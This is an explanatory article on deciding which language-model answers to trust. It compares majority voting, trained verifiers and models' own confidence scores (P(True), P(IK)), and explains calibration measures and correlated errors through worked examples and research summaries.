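# Deciding which language-model answers to trust: self-knowledge and trained verifiers as alternatives to self-agreement

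## Choosing which answer to trust

A large language model, a computer program that generates text, often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Anyone relying on the model then has to decide which answer to accept, if any, usually without a known correct answer to compare them with.

A simple and widely used way to decide which answers to trust is self-agreement, or how often a model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly on one question. If most of the samples agree, the shared answer counts as probably right. Researchers have also developed methods that rely on the model's own estimate that it is right, or on the score of a verifier, a model trained to score whether a solution is correct (many papers call it a reward model).

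An alternative to agreement is useful when a model makes the same mistake more often than it reaches the right answer. For example, a model might produce ten solutions to a maths question whose right answer is 96. Six of the solutions give 84, three give 96 and one gives 72. A system that chooses the most common answer would return 84, even though the model reached the right answer three times.

### Where ten different answers come from

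The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks the next token, often by a random draw. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. One different draw early in a complete run, called a sample, can therefore lead to a different calculation and a different final answer.

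How much the samples vary depends largely on the temperature, T. The decoder divides every logit by T before applying softmax, so token i gets probability exp(uᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary, where u stands for the logits. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 1, the more likely token has a probability of about 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the decoder always picks the most likely token, and ten runs would produce nearly the same solution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that lowering the temperature improves the quality of the text but reduces its diversity. Comparing several answers requires some of that diversity. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) settled by trial on temperature 0 when their model had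 one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

Writing out its reasoning can also make a model more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, a small model of the GPT-3 generation, with 6 billion parameters, solved 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it gave the final answer directly. The practice has grown since. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on maths questions rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used for reasoning before it answered. Written working also gives a checker more to examine than the figures 84 and 96 alone.

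### Returning one answer, or none

The standard way to act on self-agreement is to take a majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, sampled 40 solutions at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most common one, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needed no training or labels, but it did need final answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters rather than essays. Wang and colleagues based it on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge on one answer more than faulty ones do. The hypothesis fails for the ten samples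 above.

Best-of-N samples N solutions, scores each one, and returns the answer from the solution with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per problem and a verifier to score them. The system doesn't count how many solutions share an answer. If any one of the three solutions ending in 96 gets the top score, it returns 96, and the six ending in 84 only give a wrong solution more chances to score highest. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores behind each answer, is a compromise between best-of-N and majority voting. Anthropic tried both voting and a learned scoring model on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% using the scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 samples, and Anthropic reported that the gains continued past the limits of majority voting. The product Anthropic released that day did not include the technique.

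Either procedure always returns an answer, so the system must decide separately whether to give it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) formalize this decision with a scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a preprint. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ. The system should therefore answer when p exceeds τ and otherwise abstain. At τ = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

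A system that can decline to answer is judged by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both measures are needed because a system can avoid all mistakes by never answering. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to release. Compared with a filter on the model's own calibrated confidence, this component raised coverage on a trivia test from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, which it had not trained on, it still scored worse than a system that always abstains.

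The two decisions can call for different kinds of score. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict a score for the question itself. This score, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, estimated before it has seen any answer. The training target is the share of the model's samples that are right, which is 0.3 in the running example. A perfect P(IK) of 0.3 is a good reason for caution about the question, but it cannot help in choosing between 84 and 96 because it is the same for both. Choosing requires a score that differs between answers, such as P(True), the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct.

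Whether to abstain also depends on how the system chooses its answer. With τ at 0.85, a system that returned one of the ten samples at random would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.85, or −0.55, so it should abstain. The majority vote would lose 0.85. A system with a scorer good enough to pick out 96 would gain 0.15, but if it had consulted P(IK) first, it would have abstained and missed that gain. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines the steps in a more sensible order by taking the highest-scoring of several samples, then abstaining if that score is below a threshold.

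### Measuring how good a score is

A score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that get 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. To measure either, researchers mark the samples against known correct answers, called reference answers, which come with test sets but not with live questions.

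The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every confidence does not change AUROC.

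Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, regardless of how the answers are ranked. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and the fraction of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The choice of bins affects the result, so ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare.

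The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a scorer that always states a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25. Terven and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration, because the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

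The ten samples are far too few for a real evaluation, but they are enough to show how these measures can give different results. Three are right and seven are wrong, which makes 21 right–wrong pairs. The calibration error in the table uses a separate bin for each distinct score.

| Score for each of the ten samples | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | What best-of-N returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every sample | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | a random sample, right 3 times in 10 |
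| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 1 | 0.59 | 0.451 | 96 |
| share of samples with the same answer (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.364 | 84 |

The constant scorer is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 0.3 to ten answers of which three are right. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21, the best in the table. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing an answer. The second scorer ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so choosing its top-scored answer always gives 96. But it gives 0.8 to all seven wrong answers, so its Brier score is (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.451, much worse than a scorer that always gives 0.5 would get. Self-agreement has both a poor Brier score and a poor ranking here. A right sample outscores a wrong one in only 3 of 21 pairs, those where the wrong answer is the lone 72.

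Of the first two scorers, only the second can be fixed by relabelling its scores. Given some marked answers, we can change 0.9 to something near 1 and 0.8 to something near 0. Terven and colleagues used 500 marked answers to fit a smoother version, an S-shaped curve that converts their model's raw scores to probabilities. An increasing curve doesn't change the ranking. Relabelling can't fix the constant scorer because equal scores stay equal.

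Until someone does the relabelling, the second scorer is unsafe for deciding when to abstain. If all ten samples for a question were wrong, it would score each one 0.8, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would answer instead of abstaining.

Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated such a model in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a preprint from Google Research and Tel Aviv University. The model got 25% of its answers wrong, and reducing that error rate to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of its right answers as well. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.71. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model still had to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss became negligible (under 5%) only at about 0.95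 and above. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence signals mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85.

A high AUROC can be misleading when choosing among answers to the same question, because researchers usually compute it over samples from many questions together. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a scorer that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The scorer is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its pooled AUROC is 0.95, about the level at which abstention had little downside in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. But it can't help choose an answer to any single question, because it gives all the answers to that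 question the same score.

Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed measuring how often a confidence method favours a right response over a wrong one to the same question. Across nine models and four datasets, a yes-or-no self-rating had the lowest calibration error of the four methods they tried, 0.005 after rescaling, but it favoured the right response in only 52.2% of such pairs. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but favoured the right response in 62.3% of pairs. The within-question figure is the relevant one for choosing among answers, and many papers do not report it.

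### What each signal needs

The signals also differ in what somebody has to supply before they can work.

| Signal | Where the score comes from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | a count of matching final answers | only the samples |
| Self-evaluation | the model's own estimate that it is right | a prompt, or some marked answers for training or calibration |
| Outcome-supervised verifier | a model trained on whether final answers were right | reference answers for the training questions |
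| Process-supervised verifier | a model trained on the individual reasoning steps | judgments of steps |

Self-agreement requires no labels, but it is coarse. With ten samples it can take only multiples of 0.1, which is one reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates it by AUROC and not by calibration. Another measure, which takes almost no extra computation, is the probability the model assigned to its own text as it wrote. In the preprint survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating this as the probability that the answer is correct, because it measures how likely the model was to write those words, and the model may be very likely to write a mistake.

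Training a verifier on labels for each step of a solution costs much more than training one on labels for final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, another OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could label final answers automatically because their maths problems came with answers that a program can check. They found no simple way to automate the labelling of steps, so they hired people to do it. The training set contained 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

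## Why agreement among samples can endorse a wrong answer

Majority voting raised accuracy for all four language models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022, on nearly every test. PaLM-540B went from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Voting can correct a mistake, as in their example of a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far he rode between the stops. When PaLM always took the most likely next token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different steps and both reached the correct answer, 25.

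Wang and colleagues also noticed that higher agreement went with higher accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer. According to Ding's preprint *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), developers now use agreement to decide when to stop sampling, when to pass a question to a more expensive model and when to abstain. For these uses, agreement must indicate whether the answer to each question is correct, which is a stronger requirement than raising average accuracy.

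### The answer that more samples converge on

For a given question, prompt and sampling settings, a model has a fixed probability p(a) of giving each possible answer a. As the number of samples grows, the share of them giving answer a approaches p(a), by the law of large numbers. The most common answer, which wins the vote, therefore becomes the answer with the largest p(a), called the mode. As Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in the preprint *When More Sampling Hurts*, if one answer is strictly the most probable, the vote's accuracy on a question tends to 1 when the mode is right and to 0 when it is wrong. Across a whole test, accuracy tends to the fraction of questions whose mode is right.

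Suppose the proportions among the ten samples in the running example match the model's true probabilities: 0.6 for 84, 0.3 for 96 (the right answer), and 0.1 for 72. If the system breaks ties at random, its chances are as follows.

| Samples drawn | Chance that the vote returns 96 | Chance that at least one sample is 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 25% | 66% |
| 5 | 22% | 83% |
| 40 | 2% | over 99.9% |

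Extra samples make it almost certain that the model will produce the right answer and almost certain that the vote will reject it.

The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the model still gave 96 with probability 0.3 but spread the other 0.7 evenly over seven wrong answers, each would have probability 0.1 and the vote would converge on 96. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that an answer with only 20% of the samples wins if the other 80% all differ from one another.

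Much of voting's success depends on wrong samples disagreeing with each other. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, on each of 500 competition maths problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right on 45% of the problems by about 64 samples and changed little after that, although at least one sample was right on 88% of them. More than half the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most samples were wrong but gave different answers.

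Changing the sampling settings can change the accuracy at which the vote levels off. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the diversity of the samples affects both this final accuracy and how quickly the vote reaches it. Drawing more samples at the same settings only gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer at those settings.

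Samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent, just as independent tosses of a coin weighted towards heads come up mostly heads. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the Llama model and found that its success rate on a given problem varied almost no more than chance would produce. The samples behaved like independent draws from a distribution that often favoured a wrong answer.

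### Measuring how often wrong answers coincide

In the preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) uses a collision index to measure how much errors cluster. The index is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1).

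In the running example, six of the seven wrong samples give 84 and one gives 72, so the index is (6 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (7 × 6) = 30/42, or about 0.71. If the seven had instead given three different wrong answers twice each and a fourth once, the index would be 6/42, or about 0.14, and 96 would have won the vote by three samples to two.

The share of right samples is 0.3 in both cases, so a log that records only whether each sample was right is not enough to determine whether the vote would have been right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) derives bounds on what such logs can establish. Computing the collision index requires the answers themselves and a reference answer to identify the wrong ones, so a live system cannot compute it.

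### How often a confident majority is wrong

In the extreme case, every sample repeats the same error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each model's default answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Errors that resampling cannot expose therefore made up a larger share of larger models' errors.

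Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For each model, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors. The errors in one set varied between samples, while those in the other were self-consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

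Much of that collapse occurred because researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, which a detector that looks for disagreement can't catch. The test is more informative about signals that don't count matching answers. The performance of P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.63 in the same Llama comparison, which is still better than chance.

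Ding studied agreement without restricting the errors. As a course assignment, 53 graduate students sampled models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question, producing 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, and from AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding compared the level of agreement with whether the majority answer was right, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings have no consistent relationship and 1 when they match exactly. The correlation was never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

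The full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed most on GPQA, and it had the weakest correlation there. On average, 89% of its samples gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, yet its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). At least four-fifths of the samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

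It is hard to generalize from that 48% because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with 20 samples each, using fixed versions of the two models from April 2025. Each model's majority answer was right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher agreement. The difference between the models in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be reliable at that scale. When students asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement GPQA results were wrong, compared with 39% without that instruction.

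On multiple-choice questions, samples sometimes agreed on an option because of its position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of them. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Drawing fifty samples with the options in one order cannot reveal this bias, because it affects all of them alike.

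Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In Ding's simulations, a system that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples on average and made no more errors than one that always drew 50. Stopping early only requires that further samples be unlikely to change the vote, whether or not the vote is right.

### A higher average can hide many losses

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

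These results are compatible because voting usually lowers accuracy on the questions it hurts by less than it raises accuracy on the questions it helps. Suppose there are six questions. On five of them, the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often, so voting over many samples lowers accuracy from 10% to almost zero. On the sixth, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, more often than any other answer, so voting raises accuracy to almost 100%. Voting hurts accuracy on five of the six questions, yet average accuracy rises from 15% to about 17%.

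Bahuguna's percentages count every loss, however small, so read alone they exaggerate the practical damage. Someone who cares about total accuracy would still prefer majority voting. But the losses matter to someone who trusts a particular answer because a large majority of samples gave it. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy on the questions with the least agreement. Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on this test, so Qwen's result is better evidence.

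Bahuguna also looked for a low-compute way to identify the questions on which voting does harm. One system drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. With Qwen, its accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always voting over 64 samples. It used over a third fewer samples but avoided almost none of the harmful votes. A rule based on the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions did no better. That average covered about 600 tokens of reasoning, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

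Bahuguna also measured Qwen's certainty at the answer itself, as the margin between the probability of the option letter it wrote and that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favour of the chosen letter were more than 700 million to one. Right samples had somewhat larger margins than wrong ones across the whole test, but he detected no difference between right and wrong samples of the same question. He did not build a selection rule from the margins, so a more elaborate rule might still find a useful signal in them. A workshop accepted the voting results and the first two warning signals after peer review, but the later work on margins has not been peer reviewed.

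Bahuguna left the failure of agreement as an open problem. In the preprint *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of it follows from a model favouring one answer to each question. They estimated the model's preferences from some runs, simulated independent votes with the same preferences, and compared their agreement with that of other runs whose majority was wrong. On Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement for GPQA and 59–78% for AIME. For five newer open-weight models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

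So a lopsided but stable preference is enough to produce most of these wrong majorities. For the AIME results, letting the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. The analysis does not explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but do not test this.

### What happens when the model reasons first

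Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and often in size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights (the numbers set by training). He drew eight samples per question from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five tests, which gave ten comparisons.

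Switching reasoning on raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. On GPQA, the four options were the same in both modes, but wrong answers were more concentrated on one of them with reasoning on. A bias towards certain option positions cannot easily explain the change, since the weights and the prompt stayed the same.

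This comparison could be skewed because the index uses only questions with at least two wrong samples, and reasoning leaves fewer of those, presumably the harder ones. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 25 such questions with reasoning and 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. One comparison had too few questions left, and the other nine all showed higher collision with reasoning on. The individual estimates are imprecise, and in the main analysis four of the ten uncertainty ranges include zero. The evidence for the effect is its consistent direction across two models from the same family, run on the same set of tests.

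Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, because voting almost never does harm elsewhere. When most samples were right, the vote overturned them on at most 0.2% of questions. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from an average of 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on, a factor of about 2.7. It fell by a factor of 3.4 to 6.5 on the maths tests, but only by about 1.4 on GPQA Diamond.

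Voting still raised accuracy both with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, it improved the smaller model from 84.4% to 89.4% without reasoning and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it. The second gain was smaller because there were fewer errors left to fix, and voting removed a little under a third of the errors in each case. In the risky group, when a minority of samples had the right answer, models that reasoned recovered it on 9.8% of questions, compared with 14.4% for models that did not, though Althoubi had too few such questions to rule out chance. Weighting the votes by confidence did not reliably improve on a plain vote.

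Agreement also ranked answers well on MATH-500, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 for the two Qwen3 models. On the other four tests combined, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89. These figures pool many questions, so they mostly show that agreement separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot. They are still much better than Ding's weak correlations on GPQA would suggest, so a threshold for trusting agreement on one test may not work on another. The same caution applies when developers use the majority answer as a training reward, because the model learns to repeat that answer even if it is wrong.

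### Agreement between different models

Agreement between two models is strong evidence if their errors are unrelated, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model favoured each option letter, about 31% of these joint errors, or fewer than five, would be expected to match by chance. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of their 14 joint errors, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

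Matching errors can make agreement much less trustworthy. Suppose two models are each right on half of a set of four-option questions, and one model's success on a question is independent of the other's. Both are right on 25% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%. If their wrong choices were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would share a wrong answer on about 8% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be right 75% of the time. If two-thirds of their joint errors matched, as they did for GPT-4.1 and Haiku, an agreed answer would be right only 60% of the time.

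Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the error on only 9.6%. Their measure gives a lower figure than Ding's would, partly because it includes questions that the much larger Llama model got right, whereas Ding looked only at questions both models got wrong. It also requires every sample from both models to match, and the questions have no fixed list of options. Together, the results suggest that disagreement from a second model can expose many of the first model's repeated errors, but that agreement from it deserves less weight than an independent opinion would.

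Newer and larger comparisons also find shared errors. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Bahuguna describes a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of which both models answered correctly. The two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That test reworded the questions instead of resampling the answers, so it measured a slightly different kind of consistency.

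Adding more models helps less than adding the same number of independent votes, because the models' errors are correlated. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli, cited by Bay and Yearick, found an average correlation of about 0.39 among nine models acting as judges, so the nine count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than 2.6.

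## Asking a model whether it is right

Counting matching answers ignores any other information a model could give about how likely each answer is to be right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used four Anthropic models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, to test whether a model could estimate that likelihood itself. Almost all of them were base models, which are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text but not to act as assistants.

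### Probabilities on lettered options

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, where a model's probabilities are easy to read. The prompt gives the question, lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. To check calibration, the researchers pooled all the options, right and wrong, and compared the probabilities the model gave them with how often they were correct.

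The largest model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on harder tests such as TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

Calibration depended on how the answer options were presented. If the prompt doesn't list the options, a model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" mean the same thing, but each gets only a share of the probability, so neither share is the probability that the answer is right. With lettered options, each answer corresponds to a single letter. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model must write out its choice in full.

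Good calibration on multiple-choice questions shows only that a model can weigh the options against each other, whereas an open question requires it to judge whether an answer is right on its own. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting twenty examples in the prompt did not help. This is a bad sign for open questions, where all of a model's sampled answers may be wrong.

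A true-or-false format worked better. The researchers showed the model a question with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong option, and asked whether that answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

The same format lets a model judge its own answers. The model first answers an open-ended question. A second prompt repeats the question, gives that answer as the "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next token. Software reads this number directly, so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

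Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, math word problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval), and predicting the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA). P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no marked examples from the same task. It was typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic it was above 0.5 for almost every sample, right or wrong. Right samples still tended to score higher than wrong ones.

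Adding twenty marked examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The model could already do much of this ranking without the examples. The examples came from the same test as the questions, so a well-calibrated P(True) required some marked answers to similar questions.

The researchers also drew five samples, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model whether one of them was right. Showing the model the other samples clearly improved its judgments on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, where answers are short. The gain was smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval, where each sample is a whole worked solution or program.

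The list also shows the model which answers recur, so this version of P(True) can use some of the same information as a vote. In the running example, a list of five samples would contain 84 three times on average. If the model treats repetition as evidence, the list could make it more confident in that wrong answer.

As a practical test, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Larger models write more plausible answers, which should make their errors harder to spot, so they concluded that models were getting better at checking answers faster than they were getting better at producing them.

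### P(IK): judging the question

P(IK) requires training. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and marked them against the reference answer. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers added a value head, a small output layer that produces one score at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

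The repeated labels move the score towards the model's success rate. If a fraction q of the samples is right and the model predicts p, the average loss on that question is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This loss is lowest when p = q, so the best prediction in the example is 20/30, or about 0.67.

A model can answer a question correctly most of the time without knowing the answer. Suppose it is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, an example the study credits to the researcher Owain Evans. A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

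The researchers trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. The table shows the results for the largest model. To compute AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

| Test | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four-task training |
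|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model's scores ranked arithmetic questions well but were less accurate as probabilities. On LAMBADA, the scores were poor for both purposes. They were low for nearly every question, and their Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

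LAMBADA's AUROC rose to 0.853 after wider training, but that training included LAMBADA questions. GSM8K is the better test of transfer because neither version trained on it. Its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training helped on an unfamiliar task. Calibration on GSM8K was still a problem, since the trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident and the four-task version was overconfident.

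P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

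Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K. P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints from solutions that reached a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, though they still misled the model somewhat. Hints from a different problem lowered the score.

The training questions came without articles or hints, so a memorized list of familiar topics can't explain these changes. Prompt length alone doesn't explain them either, since irrelevant hints lowered the model's confidence. The score seems to reflect whether the model can produce an answer from its memory and the text in the prompt. The response to wrong hints is a weakness for any system that gives a model documents of uncertain quality. It is less clear whether P(IK) measures something particular to the model or just the difficulty of the question, since a comparison of two models found only a small model-specific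 effect.

The same study found that, on programming tasks, the variety of a model's answers became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. The study measured variety as the entropy of 200 samples per question.

### How training as an assistant affects calibration

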